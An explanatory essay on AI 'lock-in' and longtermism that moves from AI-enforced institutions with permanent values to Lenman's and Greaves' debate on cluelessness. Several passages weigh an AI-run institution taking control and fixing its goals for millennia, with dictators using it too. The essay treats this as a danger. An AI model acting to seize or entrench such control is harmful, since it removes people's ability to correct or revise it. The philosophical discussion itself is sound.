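American judges have changed how the US Constitution is interpreted over more than two centuries, even where its words have stayed the same. An AI system that understood what a document's writers meant could prevent such changes. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two of the Constitution's main supporters, and treating their answers as final.

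If such an institution took control, events would depend mainly on its conduct, as the argument about time assumes, but some forecasts would become much more reliable. We could be more confident that it would enforce a certain rule in 3026 than anyone can be about a present-day government.

But Finnveden and colleagues argue only that this would be possible. Even someone in 2026 who was certain it would happen couldn't say whose values would last, so the uncertainty would be concentrated in the few years when people or AI systems made that choice. An institution with permanent goals might also keep changing everything else to achieve them. For example, its electricity use could rise a thousandfold while its constitution stayed the same.

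There might be several such institutions. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if the institutions' values conflicted. They might fight until one was left, or make a bargain that none of them had planned. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case rival institutions around different stars could last side by side. That seems plausible, but nobody has experience of wars between star systems.

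A predictable future could also be a terrible one. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss these methods as a danger because a dictator could use them too, and because two countries could permanently bind themselves to a treaty that both later regret.

### Whether long-range planning was already hopeless

Some philosophers think that nobody could plan for the distant future even before AI. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who attacks a village but spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything we do affects who meets whom and when children are conceived, and so who will be alive centuries from now. Lenman concluded that the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and that we have no idea whether the total is good or bad.

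Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this is often harmless. If you help someone across the road, you may delay a driver and change which children are born. But you have no more reason to expect a future tyrant if you help than if you walk past. The unknown effects balance out in your expectations, so you can decide by the effects you know about.

She thought other cases were harder. Giving out mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it may also affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments don't cancel out, because we don't know how to weigh them against each other. Suppose a plan has a foreseeable benefit of *g*, and its long-run effects could reasonably be worth anything from −*m* to *m* on average. The plan's total value is then between *g* − *m* and *g* + *m*. If *m* is larger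 than *g*, we can't say whether the plan is better than doing nothing.

It is often hard to tell whether a plan for AI would have its intended effect. To slow down rapid AI progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend safety regulations that would delay it, but they also consider starting it sooner. Faster improvement in software now would leave less room for a sudden jump later, and so might spread the change over more years. Both proposals are meant to give people more time, but it is hard to be confident about which would. Vinge similarly wondered which nudge was the right one.

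Lock-in partly answers Lenman. The effects of most choices may get lost among countless others, but if a few choices fix an institution for a million years, people who influence those choices could have a lasting effect in a direction they intended. *Is there anything we can do* makes this case without much confidence that such events will happen, but considers them likely enough to work on. Lenman could reply that we still don't know which institution would turn out best over a million years. One response is to delay irreversible choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for instance, an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until people have had time to think about who should own the stars.

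Lenman's problem is about whether we can tell which plans are *better*, and it would arise even if computers had never existed. It gives no reason to think forecasts lack meaning, and it doesn't affect plans with nearer aims. The woman in the village could plan for the winter, though not for the twentieth century. A superintelligence might shorten the period over which such plans work. If technology moved ten times as fast, a plan that would now stay useful for twenty years might be out of date in two.
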